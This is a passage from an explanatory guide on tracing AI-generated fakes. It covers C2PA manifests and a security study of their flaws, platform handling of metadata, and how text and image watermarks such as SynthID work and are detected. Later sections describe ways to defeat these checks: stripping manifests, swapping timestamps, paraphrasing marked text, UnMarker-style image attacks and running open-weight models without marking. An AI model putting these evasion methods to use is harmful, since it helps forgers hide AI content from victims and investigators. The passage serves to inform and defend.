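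Revoking a certificate tells everyone to stop accepting it. More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, ran the forged image through two checkers. Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.

The Nikon forgery is one example in the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the C2PA standard. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They tested the standard against five goals. C2PA claims only the first two, but the researchers argue that any such system needs all five.

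1. **Claim integrity.** Checkers detect tampering with the manifest.
2. **Weak file integrity.** Checkers detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. **Timestamp agreement.** The signing device and the checker agree on when the signing happened.
4. **Validator consistency.** Checkers that use the same version and trust lists reach the same answer.
5. **Strong file integrity.** Checkers detect a change to any part of the file.

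They concluded that the standard and the products built on it meet none of the five. The researchers consider the underlying cryptographic methods well tested and blame the way C2PA combined them. The most damaging flaw is that checking whether a certificate has been revoked is optional. Without that check, a thief can sign anything with a stolen key, and every other guarantee fails too. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because querying an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is verifying. It also prohibited the alternative of downloading a list of all revoked certificates, which the researchers think would protect privacy better.

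An outside service can stamp the signature with a date, but nothing in the signed data refers to that stamp. The researchers replaced it, and the checkers displayed the new date without a warning. If the restaurateur sent the provider a false date, the provider would search the wrong part of its logs. A time recorded in one of the signed assertions is safer, because changing it would break the signature.

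They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had left the location out of the hash so that users could remove it for privacy, so a conforming checker accepted the file and displayed the false location. Another file, from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State, passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. The restaurateur should therefore run the check early and keep a dated copy of the result with the file.

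C2PA does not seem to have published a reply. IPTC, which promotes the standard, wrote in July 2026 that recent versions had fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues agree in part, since version 2.3, released in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA presents certification under its conformance programme as an independent sign that a product implements the standard correctly. The researchers found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports, with no examination of source code. They studied an early version of the programme, so it may have become stricter.

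Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now. For someone tracing a fake, though, a trusted manifest from an AI provider is better evidence than one from a camera. Most of these attacks make a fake look like a photograph or change its details, and they do not let an outsider sign as OpenAI without OpenAI's key. The main exception is that someone can give a real photograph an AI label by running it through an AI editor. If the manifest records an edit, the restaurateur should look at the ingredient before she calls the whole picture generated.

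### Which tools, cameras and phones sign

Most of the manifests now in use come from AI tools. By July 2026 OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attached them to AI-generated content. In Adobe's business applications for customer marketing, users cannot turn this off, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but when Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested Meta AI in March 2026, the tool added an ordinary, unsigned metadata tag instead. Anyone can edit an unsigned tag, so it is much weaker evidence than a signed manifest.

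Camera makers have been slower to adopt signing. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) dates the first camera support to 2022, from Leica and Nikon, with Sony and Fujifilm following in 2024. Its writer spent two weeks with a browser extension that displays credentials and found it mostly useless because so few products worked together. By mid-2026 Canon offered signing on two professional models, specifically for news organisations. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs as the user takes them, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs images the user has edited with AI.

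In September, Apple (2026) introduced a different system, Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs data at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result. Apple argues that C2PA attaches its record after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed, and that it can expose photographers in dangerous places by linking images to a device or a person. Gregory, who heads the human rights group Witness, has argued for more than a decade that cameras should have such a feature, and he welcomed the news in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Developers were less impressed. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) collects their objections, including that someone could photograph a screen and that a photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's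 cloud. The feature may help someone prove that a real photograph is real, but it does not help trace a fake.

Some publishers and public bodies have started signing as well. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast, and the British government was testing signing on some of its content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025 and had passed 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

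### What platforms do with the manifest

A social network can read the manifest, show its contents to users, and keep it in the copies that people download. Many read the manifest or show its contents but don't keep it in downloads, the copies investigators usually have.

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms read the metadata and show it to users. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

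| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 | Content it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised Google's and OpenAI's, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all of OpenAI's, missed some of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed some of Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Recognised some of Meta's |

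IPTC explains that some gaps arose because OpenAI and Google use different versions of the standard and Pinterest could read only the simpler one. LinkedIn looked for C2PA data but ignored the unsigned tag that Meta uses, while Instagram seemed to do the reverse. The tester uploaded fresh files directly and did not try to disguise them, so the results show roughly the best that a victim could expect in March 2026. TikTok has since joined the steering committee. It reports labelling over 3 billion videos as AI-generated, but that total also includes labels from users and from watermarks.

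A platform can show a label on a post even after removing the manifest from the file. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" badge on signed images and lets users click on it for details, but it strips the manifest from the image it displays, so nobody can save that copy and check it. Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that sending a signed image as a Facebook message and downloading it again also removes the manifest. Companies have little reason to keep manifests. They add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive at the scale of a social network, and platforms re-encode uploads anyway to save space.

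In June 2026, a group called AI Identifiers tested nine major platforms and found that only three accepted signed files automatically, according to *Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation steps or older publishing systems that strip metadata. The review does not name the platforms, so it supports the general pattern but does not help a victim who wants to know about a particular site. The think tank RAND reached a similar view that month in *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. According to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide by the marketing firm Make Influence, RAND argues that C2PA needs every step from capture to display to honour the standard, which is unrealistic while most platforms recompress uploads.

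Platforms re-encode copyrighted and uncopyrighted images in the same way, so copyright does not keep a manifest in the file when people repost it. Files that anyone can freely copy may, however, be re-encoded more often. A forger can also remove the manifest directly. C2PA acknowledges that its design can reveal tampering with a manifest but does not protect against its complete removal.

### When the checker finds nothing

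The restaurateur will most likely find no manifest. IPTC's Metawatch project, which looks for manifests in images on news websites, analysed 6,845 images in its run of 1 July 2026 and found manifests in 15, or 0.22%. Runs on 19 May and 3 June had found four and five manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* lists thirteen of the 15 as valid, one as changed since signing, and one as having an expired certificate. Four came from IPTC's own website, where it signs its blog images. OpenAI, Adobe and Canva had signed the other eleven, and no camera maker had signed any. The project does not cover social networks, where re-encoding is routine.

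When so few pictures carry a manifest, finding none barely changes the odds that a picture is generated. Suppose the restaurateur starts out thinking that a picture is equally likely to be generated or real. For illustration, suppose also that 1% of the generated pictures in circulation still carry a manifest and 0.1% of the real ones do. If the checker finds nothing, the chance that the picture is generated falls from 50% to 49.8% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.999)).

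IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will eventually be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy, and C2PA already advises people to treat such content cautiously. If 90% of real photographs in circulation kept their manifests, and still only 1% of generated pictures did, the chance that a picture without a manifest was AI-generated would rise from 50% to about 91%. Manifests are far less common than that today, so following C2PA's advice would mean suspecting more than 99% of the images that Metawatch examined, including many honest news photographs. Epstein gives investigators sounder advice for now, which is that a missing manifest does not show that a file is authentic or free of AI.

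### Recovering a stripped manifest

C2PA partly remedies stripping with what it calls soft binding. When a tool signs a picture, it also stores a copy of the manifest in an online database and links the picture to that copy without relying on the metadata. The link can be a watermark that carries an identifier, or a fingerprint that the tool computes from the picture and stores beside the manifest. A checker can later read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint from a stripped copy of the picture and use it to look up the manifest. Hard binding fails when one byte changes, but these methods can survive simple cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots.

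For this to help the restaurateur, the tool must have stored the manifest before the forger stripped it, and the database must still exist. IPTC warns that these databases can be costly to maintain. The watermark must also point to a particular record. One that carries only "made by this tool" cannot be used to retrieve the manifest. Google applies both C2PA data and its SynthID watermark to images from Gemini, and OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID too, but finding both in one file does not show that they are linked.

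A checker also has to find the right database. Most watermarking systems are secret, because publishing the method would help people remove the mark, so the checker has to query every system on C2PA's list. Adobe has suggested adding a second, open watermark called TrustMark that only identifies which system to query. C2PA describes the idea in its guidance but has not made it part of the standard. Anyone can reverse an open watermark, so TrustMark protects against accidental loss but not against forgers.

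Matching is also probabilistic, so a checker may fail to recognise a copy or may match it to someone else's picture. Attackers can deliberately construct an image that matches another image's record. A false match could lead the restaurateur to accuse the wrong tool, and then the wrong customer of that tool. IPTC recommends that databases store a thumbnail of the original so that a person can compare the two pictures. The comparison would also show her what the forger changed after the generator signed the file, which a recovered manifest does not record.

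## Checking for an invisible watermark

A picture that has lost its manifest through copying may still contain a watermark. A watermark is part of the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it usually remains in an ordinary copy. The restaurateur needs the matching detector to find the watermark, and whether she can use it depends on which company's tool made the content and whether the content is a picture or text.

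### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), "overcast" and "grey" are both likely after "The weather today was cold and", and readers rarely care which is used. A text watermark hides a pattern in hundreds of these small choices.

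The French AI company Mistral, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, credits Kirchenbauer and colleagues with an early version, from 2023, which is also the easiest to follow. For each new word, the software takes these steps:

1. It feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a function whose results look random, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured ("green") words and the rest.
2. It raises the probability of every green word slightly.
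3. It draws the next word as usual.

The split changes with the preceding text. The same word may be green in one sentence and not in the next, so no word is consistently favoured for a reader to notice. Anyone with the key can recreate each split and count the green words, without needing the prompt or the model.

The count means something only in comparison with what chance would produce. The usual measure is

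z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of favoured words in the passage, T is the total number of words, and g is the share of favoured words to expect in unmarked text. The top line is the surplus of favoured words over the expected number, gT. The bottom line is the standard deviation, roughly the amount by which chance alone usually moves the count.

If a watermark key favours half the vocabulary, an unmarked passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A count of 130 gives a z-score of about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 passages. A 40-word passage with the same proportion of favoured words would contain 26, giving a z-score of only 1.9, which unmarked text would reach about once in 35 passages. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate needs a z-score of about 2.3, so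 it would flag the longer passage but not the shorter one.

The figure of 1 in 90,000 is the chance that an unmarked passage would score at least this high, not the chance that a person wrote the passage. If a review site ran ten million unmarked reviews of that length through the detector, about 110 would reach the same score.

Repetition can also distort the count. If a passage repeats a phrase ten times, its words fall on the same side of the same splits each time, and a detector that counted every repetition would treat one coincidence as ten pieces of evidence. Well-designed detectors therefore count each repeated sequence only once.

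### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

A drawback of the green-list method is that it pushes the model towards words it would otherwise choose less often. Later methods leave the model's probabilities alone and change only the source of randomness. Mistral compares this to replacing coin tosses with a secret formula that produces heads and tails equally often. An observer couldn't tell the difference, but someone who knows the formula can replay it and check whether the tosses match. An ordinary coin would match 12 given tosses only about once in 4,100 tries.

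SynthID-Text, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to this family. Anthropic uses a version of it for its Claude models, although United Nations University had earlier guessed that Claude used a green list. It chooses each word through a small knockout tournament:

1. The software draws several candidates, say eight, from the model's own probabilities. A likely word can take several of the eight places.
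2. It uses the key, the last few words and the candidate itself to calculate a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round.
3. It pairs the candidates. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The four winners meet in a second round with new scores, and the last two meet in a third. The winner becomes the next word.

Someone with the key can recalculate the score of every word in a passage. The scores average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text, because high-scoring candidates win more often. Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, so working software calculates the odds of the final result instead of drawing every candidate.

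A single round with two candidates shows why the scoring does not favour any word overall. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%. Half the time, both candidates are the same word and the scores make no difference. The other half, the candidates differ and the word with the higher score wins. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the overall chance of "overcast" rises to 75%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 25%. The key produces both cases equally often, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time.

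OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, relies on a similar balance. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, illustrated it for a Chinese science newspaper with the words "warm" and "cold" (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Half the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and half give it 30%, which averages to the original 50%.

With a fixed key, some older schemes always choose the same next word after the same preceding words, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. OpenAI measures and limits how much freedom of choice the watermark uses up. Mistral picks one of several hidden sets of keys at random for each request.

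### Why short, factual and code text holds little signal

A watermark can work only where the model has a real choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". The only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark key cannot affect it.

In a one-round tournament, when two words are equally likely, the winner has a score of 1 about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. When the model gives one word a probability of 99%, the figure is about 50.5%, because nearly all the pairs consist of the same word twice. To reach an average z of 4.2, the detector would need about 290 words of the first kind of text and more than 180,000 of the second. Real systems use more rounds and need far fewer words, but predictable text always contributes much less per word.

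Computer code is mostly predictable, since a program breaks if the model picks a different term. Anthropic therefore expects to find the signal mainly in places such as the comments programmers leave for each other. Light proofreading also leaves little signal, because the model chooses only the few words it corrects.

In OpenAI's tests, textGrain's detector worked better on longer passages. With the false positive rate set to 1%, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics. Mistral's newer method detected 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, and beat both textGrain and SynthID-Text in the company's comparison.

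These numbers are discouraging for many victims of harmful text. If the restaurateur's rival also used a chatbot to write a fake review about food poisoning, the review would probably be about fifty words long. A threat may be a single line. A fabricated news article or a long forged report gives a detector much more text to analyze.

### Watermarks in images, sound and video

A picture has millions of pixel values, and small changes to them are invisible, so there is plenty of room for a hidden signal. Image watermarks usually rely on two neural networks. The embedder takes a picture and a string of bits, called the payload, and returns a picture that looks the same. The reader takes a picture and estimates the payload.

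Developers train the embedder and the reader together. For each training picture, the embedder adds a payload, and software crops, compresses or recolours the picture before passing it to the reader. Training adjusts both networks to reduce visible changes and misread bits. After many rounds, the embedder spreads the payload across the picture in a form that the reader can still recover from a damaged copy. Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) lists cropping, compression, filters and screenshots among the changes that Google's mark should survive.

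A watermark reader can use the same kind of counting as a text detector to decide whether a mark is present. Suppose a tool puts the same 48-bit pattern into every picture, and the reader recovers at least 40 of those bits correctly from the rat picture. If each bit read from an unmarked picture matched the pattern only by chance, like a coin toss, about one unmarked picture in 600,000 would match on at least 40 bits.

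The payload can also carry an identifier that distinguishes one output from another. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible values, so 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion. But a longer payload is harder to hide and to recover from a poor copy, because the same picture must hold more information.

SynthID puts its watermark in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio. In an October 2025 paper, DeepMind's researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on images they had altered in ways meant to be as damaging as possible. SynthID-O found 99.72% of the marks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the next best method found 83.37% (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). OpenAI's figure of 80% for a 150-word psychology passage is much lower than SynthID-O's.

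### What a hit means

A watermark hit usually identifies the tool but not the user. Claude's text watermark contains no information about the person, the organisation or the conversation. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark. A hit also lacks the creation time and edit history that a manifest might have given the restaurateur, so the provider has less information to search its logs with.

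A hit also doesn't show that the AI invented the content. Suppose a customer who fell ill writes an honest review in Portuguese and has Claude translate it. The English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, but the complaint is the customer's own. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists proofreading, summarising and file conversion as other ways a person's work can pick up a mark. Google likewise says a hit on a picture means that an AI model probably "edited or generated" the file.

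Google's portal reports whether a picture carries SynthID, but several companies use that mark, and the portal apparently doesn't name the company. The restaurateur can narrow this down by uploading the same file to OpenAI's checker, which looks only for marks from OpenAI's own tools. If both find a mark, she should write to OpenAI. If only Google's does, the picture probably came from Google or one of its other partners, although OpenAI's checker might have missed the mark.

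She should send that letter quickly and ask the company to keep its logs. Although the watermark will still be in her copy next year, the log entry may be gone.

### One detector for each mark

Two companies that use the same watermarking method cannot read each other's marks if each has its own key. Anthropic can test a passage for Claude's mark, but if there is no mark, it cannot tell whether a person or another company's model wrote the passage. An investigator with an anonymous text therefore has to test it separately for every provider that might have produced it.

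Each additional test adds another chance of error. Suppose she runs an unmarked review through ten unrelated detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate. The chance that all ten correctly find nothing is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. That leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one false hit, nearly ten times the rate for a single detector. A false hit would also point to a particular company, so she might spend months seeking records from a provider that had nothing to do with the review.

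She can avoid most of this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. If each detector had a 0.1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false hit across all ten would be about 1%. Each test would then need a z-score of about 3.1 instead of about 2.3, so she would miss more genuine marks, particularly in short passages.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a place contains than to judging single items, much as public health officials test a town's sewage without testing each resident. Suppose a review site tests 10,000 reviews with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 500, the site can work out that about 5% of its reviews carry the mark. But around 95 of the 500 flagged reviews would be false hits, so accusing all 500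 reviewers would wrong about a fifth of them. The argument is persuasive for a site owner who wants to know the scale of a problem, but an estimate for the whole site does not help the restaurateur find out who made the one picture and one review she has.

A shared detector would avoid much of the repeated testing. A European Commission study (2026) includes among its criteria for judging text marks whether one approach could work across providers and techniques. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies the variety of methods and the lack of agreement between their makers as obstacles. Several companies have partly solved the problem for pictures, sound and video by adopting Google's system, but text has no equivalent yet.

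### Which companies mark their output, and who can check

Google has the widest watermarking coverage. Its Gemini tools apply SynthID to images, video, audio and text. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October the totals were 180 billion and 240,000 years, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déploie une version améliorée de son détecteur de contenus IA SynthID* (2026). Google therefore marked roughly half a billion images and videos a day between those dates. The totals count files when they are marked and do not show how many marked copies are in circulation.

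OpenAI adopted SynthID for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface (API) on 19 May 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It also kept C2PA manifests. It had used manifests and visible watermarks for its video generator, Sora.

Text was the last medium to be watermarked. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks, in response to the EU's AI Act. Business customers who use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A fake review written with ChatGPT in Ohio will therefore usually have no watermark. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It also watermarks text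 from older Claude models, though on some of them the watermark is unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

| Company | Images | Audio and video | Text | Who can run the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID | SynthID-Text in Gemini | Anyone who signs in, for images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | SynthID and manifest | SynthID on supported audio | textGrain, by default only in the EU | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs; approved researchers and expert organisations, for text |
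| Anthropic | Manifest on supported files | No watermark announced | Version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Anyone, for manifests; eligible organisations, for text |

Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google's portal can read their marks. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that it will cover Apple's models "soon". In Indicator's test in March, Meta's tool added only an unsigned tag, but by August InfoQ listed C2PA metadata among its marks.

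Google first opened its detector website to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers, and most other people had to ask Gemini about a file. In May 2026 it announced checks in Search and Chrome, according to Quartz (2026). It opened the website to everyone in early October. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to recognise content from Google and its partners. The site accepts 20 file formats, limits daily checks and bans automated bulk checking. Google advises people to upload the best-quality copy they have, which is another reason to save the file as the source website serves it.

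Google deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. The restaurateur need not worry about this, but Dana, the teacher, may reasonably not want to send a fake nude of herself to any company. She could ask the police whether they can arrange the test.

Access to text detectors is much narrower. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and European civil society bodies, along with some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI reviews applications case by case, and says it restricts access because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. A private victim does not qualify for either, so the restaurateur's best chance is to persuade a journalist or fact-checker who has access to test the review.

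### Open-weight models

All these watermarks work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. The text methods described here add the mark in the software that picks the words, which is separate from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that leaves out the watermarking step. Image generators often add the mark after they finish the picture. The published code for Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image generator, did this, and users could disable the mark by deleting a line.

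Google has released its text watermarking code, so conscientious people who run models themselves can add a mark. They would normally use a private key, though, so no one else could detect the mark without their help. Researchers have also trained image generators whose weights produce a mark directly, so there is no separate watermarking step to delete. Someone who has the weights can still train the model further until the mark fades.

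Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, note that a model run locally leaves no log with the provider either, so a forger who plans ahead can avoid both the watermark and the log entry by running one. But many people use open-weight models through a website, and the company that runs it can add a watermark and keep logs like any other provider. The restaurateur's rival was more likely caught because he used whatever image app was already on his phone.

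## How far a watermark, or its absence, can be trusted

If a detector finds no watermark in the rat picture, the picture may never have had one, or it may have lost it before reaching the restaurateur. To judge which is more likely, she needs to know how often watermarks survive accidental and deliberate changes to a picture. If the detector does find a watermark, a forger may have added it to mislead her.

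### Compression, crops and screenshots

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured how well watermarks survive ordinary handling. They added openly available watermarks to images, sound and video, altered the copies in dozens of ways, and counted how often they could still read the mark. They also tested fingerprints, since a provider can use either a watermark or a fingerprint to find a file's stored record. They work for a company that develops provenance software, though it made none of the methods they compared.

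JPEG compression can leave a watermark detectable but damage the identifier it carries. After researchers saved pictures as JPEGs at quality 75, a common setting for sharing files, Meta's PixelSeal still returned 98.8% of its 256 bits correctly at the strength they judged best. Every picture passed a test for the expected payload, but only 32% returned all 256 bits correctly. An identifier with one wrong bit points to the wrong log entry or to none. Adobe's TrustMark, which uses part of its payload for error correction, returned the complete identifier from every compressed picture.

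Cropping affects some methods much more than others. When the researchers kept the middle 70% of each side, about 60% of TrustMark's bits were correct, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When they kept only half of each side, TrustMark and Meta's Video Seal both fell to chance, while PixelSeal still had 83% of its bits correct. Watermark Anything, which looks for the mark region by region, had 96% correct. Marks also survived less well in small pictures than in large ones, because each bit has fewer pixels to occupy. The restaurateur should therefore test the largest copy she can find.

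Two papers reached different results on whether marks survive screenshots because they tested different things. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* simulated a screenshot by shrinking the picture, compressing it and enlarging it again, and all 500 PixelSeal marks survived, with at least 90% of their bits correct. Kazempourradi and colleagues instead placed the picture inside an image of a whole screen, as when someone captures a post with its buttons and borders, and neither TrustMark nor a good fingerprint survived. If the restaurateur has only that kind of capture, cropping it to the picture may help the detector. She should also keep the uncropped capture, since it may show the account name.

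The table gives the share of altered copies from which each method could still identify or confirm the original.

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% (TrustMark) | 61% (DINOv2) | 69% |
| Sound | 24% (AudioSeal) | 67% (Chromaprint) | 71% |
| Video | 92% (Video Seal) | 62% (ISCC Video-Code) | 92% |

These figures weight every alteration equally, including drastic ones such as heavy cropping, so watermarks probably survive an ordinary repost better than the figures suggest. The video figure is too optimistic, however, because the researchers already knew which payload to look for. Neither audio method survived a change of pitch or speed. When the researchers reduced a recording to roughly the quality of an old telephone line, the accuracy of one version of AudioSeal fell to chance, while another version kept 99.9% of its bits. That difference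 could matter to someone who has a recording of a cloned voice on a phone call. A provider that stores fingerprints has to compute them after adding the watermark, because the watermark alone changed one standard fingerprint beyond recognition in 62% of images.

The benchmark did not include SynthID, the mark the restaurateur is most likely to encounter. In DeepMind's own tests, its detection rate was 99.72%. The share of marks that survive affects how much she can conclude from finding none. Suppose a particular provider marks everything its tool makes, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool made the picture. If 99% of marks survive, finding none cuts that chance to about 1%. If only 62% survive, it falls to about 28% (0.38 ÷ 1.38). Finding a mark is much stronger evidence in either case. With a 0.1% false positive rate, it raises the chance to more than 99%, even if only 62%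 of marks survive.

Light editing weakens a text mark in the same gradual way. In *ByteMark* (2026), researchers deleted 15% of the words in each passage or inserted the same share of random tokens. After either edit, passages carrying SynthID's text mark, or any of three of the four others tested, would still outscore human-written ones more than 95% of the time. A detector with a fixed threshold could still miss many edited passages, because editing lowers their scores.

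Suppose someone deletes 30 words at random from the 200-word passage in the green-list example, which had 130 favoured words and a z-score of 4.2. If the split for each word depends only on the word before it, about 145 of the remaining 170 words keep their original split, and z falls to about 3.3. If the split depends on the four preceding words, only about 89 keep it, and z falls to about 2.0, below the 2.3 that a detector with a 1% false positive rate requires. *VOW* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own scheme, which kept more of its signal after editing when it used one word of context than when it used four.

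### The argument that someone can always remove a strong mark

The 2023 paper *Watermarks in the Sand* argues that any watermark can be removed by someone who can make small changes to an answer and tell whether each new version is as good as the last. This person doesn't need the watermark's key or its detector. Almost any prompt has a vast number of equally good answers, and a detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of them. If the person keeps only the changes that preserve quality, then after enough changes the text is practically a random choice among all the good answers, so it is very unlikely to carry the watermark.

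The conclusion assumes that a reasonable number of changes will take the text far from its starting point, which mathematicians call rapid mixing. It also assumes that the judge of quality is reliable, because otherwise the text gets worse as it changes.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on AI-generated text and found problems with each. Every text still had traces of the original after hundreds of edits. The best automated judges of quality were right about 77% of the edits, and their errors add up over repeated edits. If the judgements were independent, ten in a row would all be right only about 7% of the time. The automated attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and this success rate fell to 10% when people reviewed the quality of the results.

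This is a good reply to the claim that removal is inevitable in practice, though the mathematics still holds. It will also soon be out of date, because the 77% figure comes from 2025 models, and a better judge would make the attack work better. The larger problem is that the theory assumes an attacker who works in small steps, but someone who wants to remove a text watermark can have another model rewrite the whole passage.

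### What rewriting does to a text mark

Suppose the rival has another chatbot rewrite the 200-word passage at the same length, and the new version contains 112 favoured words instead of 130. The surplus over the expected 100 falls from 30 to 12, and z falls to 12 ÷ 7.1, or about 1.7. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 22 passages. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate would therefore miss the rewritten passage, and one loose enough to catch it would wrongly flag more than 4% of unmarked passages.

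Tests on real schemes gave similar or worse results. *VOW* reports that none of the watermarks it evaluated stayed reliably detectable after two OpenAI models, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrased the marked passages. Someone can have a text paraphrased without knowing anything about the watermark, or even whether there is one. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so a fake review would be just as useful afterward, but a forged letter that has to sound like a particular person might become less convincing.

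*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined how often a watermark would still be detectable if a court needed it as evidence. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from every passage in which detectors had originally found one from either of two well-known schemes, and from 58 of the 59 in which they had found SynthID's. The study also cites an earlier test in which SynthID's detection rate fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

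However, the detectors in this study found only 17% to 30% of marked passages even before paraphrasing, far below the 80% that OpenAI reports for textGrain at about 150 words. The result is therefore better evidence of how paraphrasing affects a watermark than of how often a company's own detector would succeed on intact text.

*PURA* (2026) describes a newer method that does better. In the paper's own tests against six kinds of editing, including full paraphrasing, the method read more than 85% of the payload bits correctly, even with a 36-bit payload. If 31 of 36 bits match a payload that the investigator already expects, the match is probably not a coincidence, since random bits would match that well about once in 155,000 tries. But an investigator trying to read an unknown account number needs all 36 bits, and five wrong ones would lead her to somebody else's account or to no account.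 Error correction could repair some of them but would shorten the identifier. No company in the earlier comparison of text watermarks has announced that it uses PURA.

### Removing marks from pictures

A watermark in a picture is harder to remove by accident than one in a paragraph, but it can often be removed deliberately. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner presented a general attack that works without access to the detector, the watermark's design or any similar model. They tested it on seven leading research schemes, including two that change a picture's structure and had resisted earlier attacks. After the attack, the most resistant scheme's detector found the mark in only 43% of pictures. The attack crops the picture slightly and otherwise confines its changes to places where people are unlikely to notice them.

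The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, reports that UnMarker succeeded more than half the time on several companies' models, including Google's SynthID. DeepMind's 99.72% appears to conflict with that result. But DeepMind's figure appeared later in 2025 and describes SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, under alterations chosen by DeepMind's own researchers, so neither number shows how today's SynthID would fare against UnMarker. The announcement's title also overstates the finding, because a watermark that survives a skilled attack 43% of the time still exposes many forgeries, and most forgers will not attempt such an attack.

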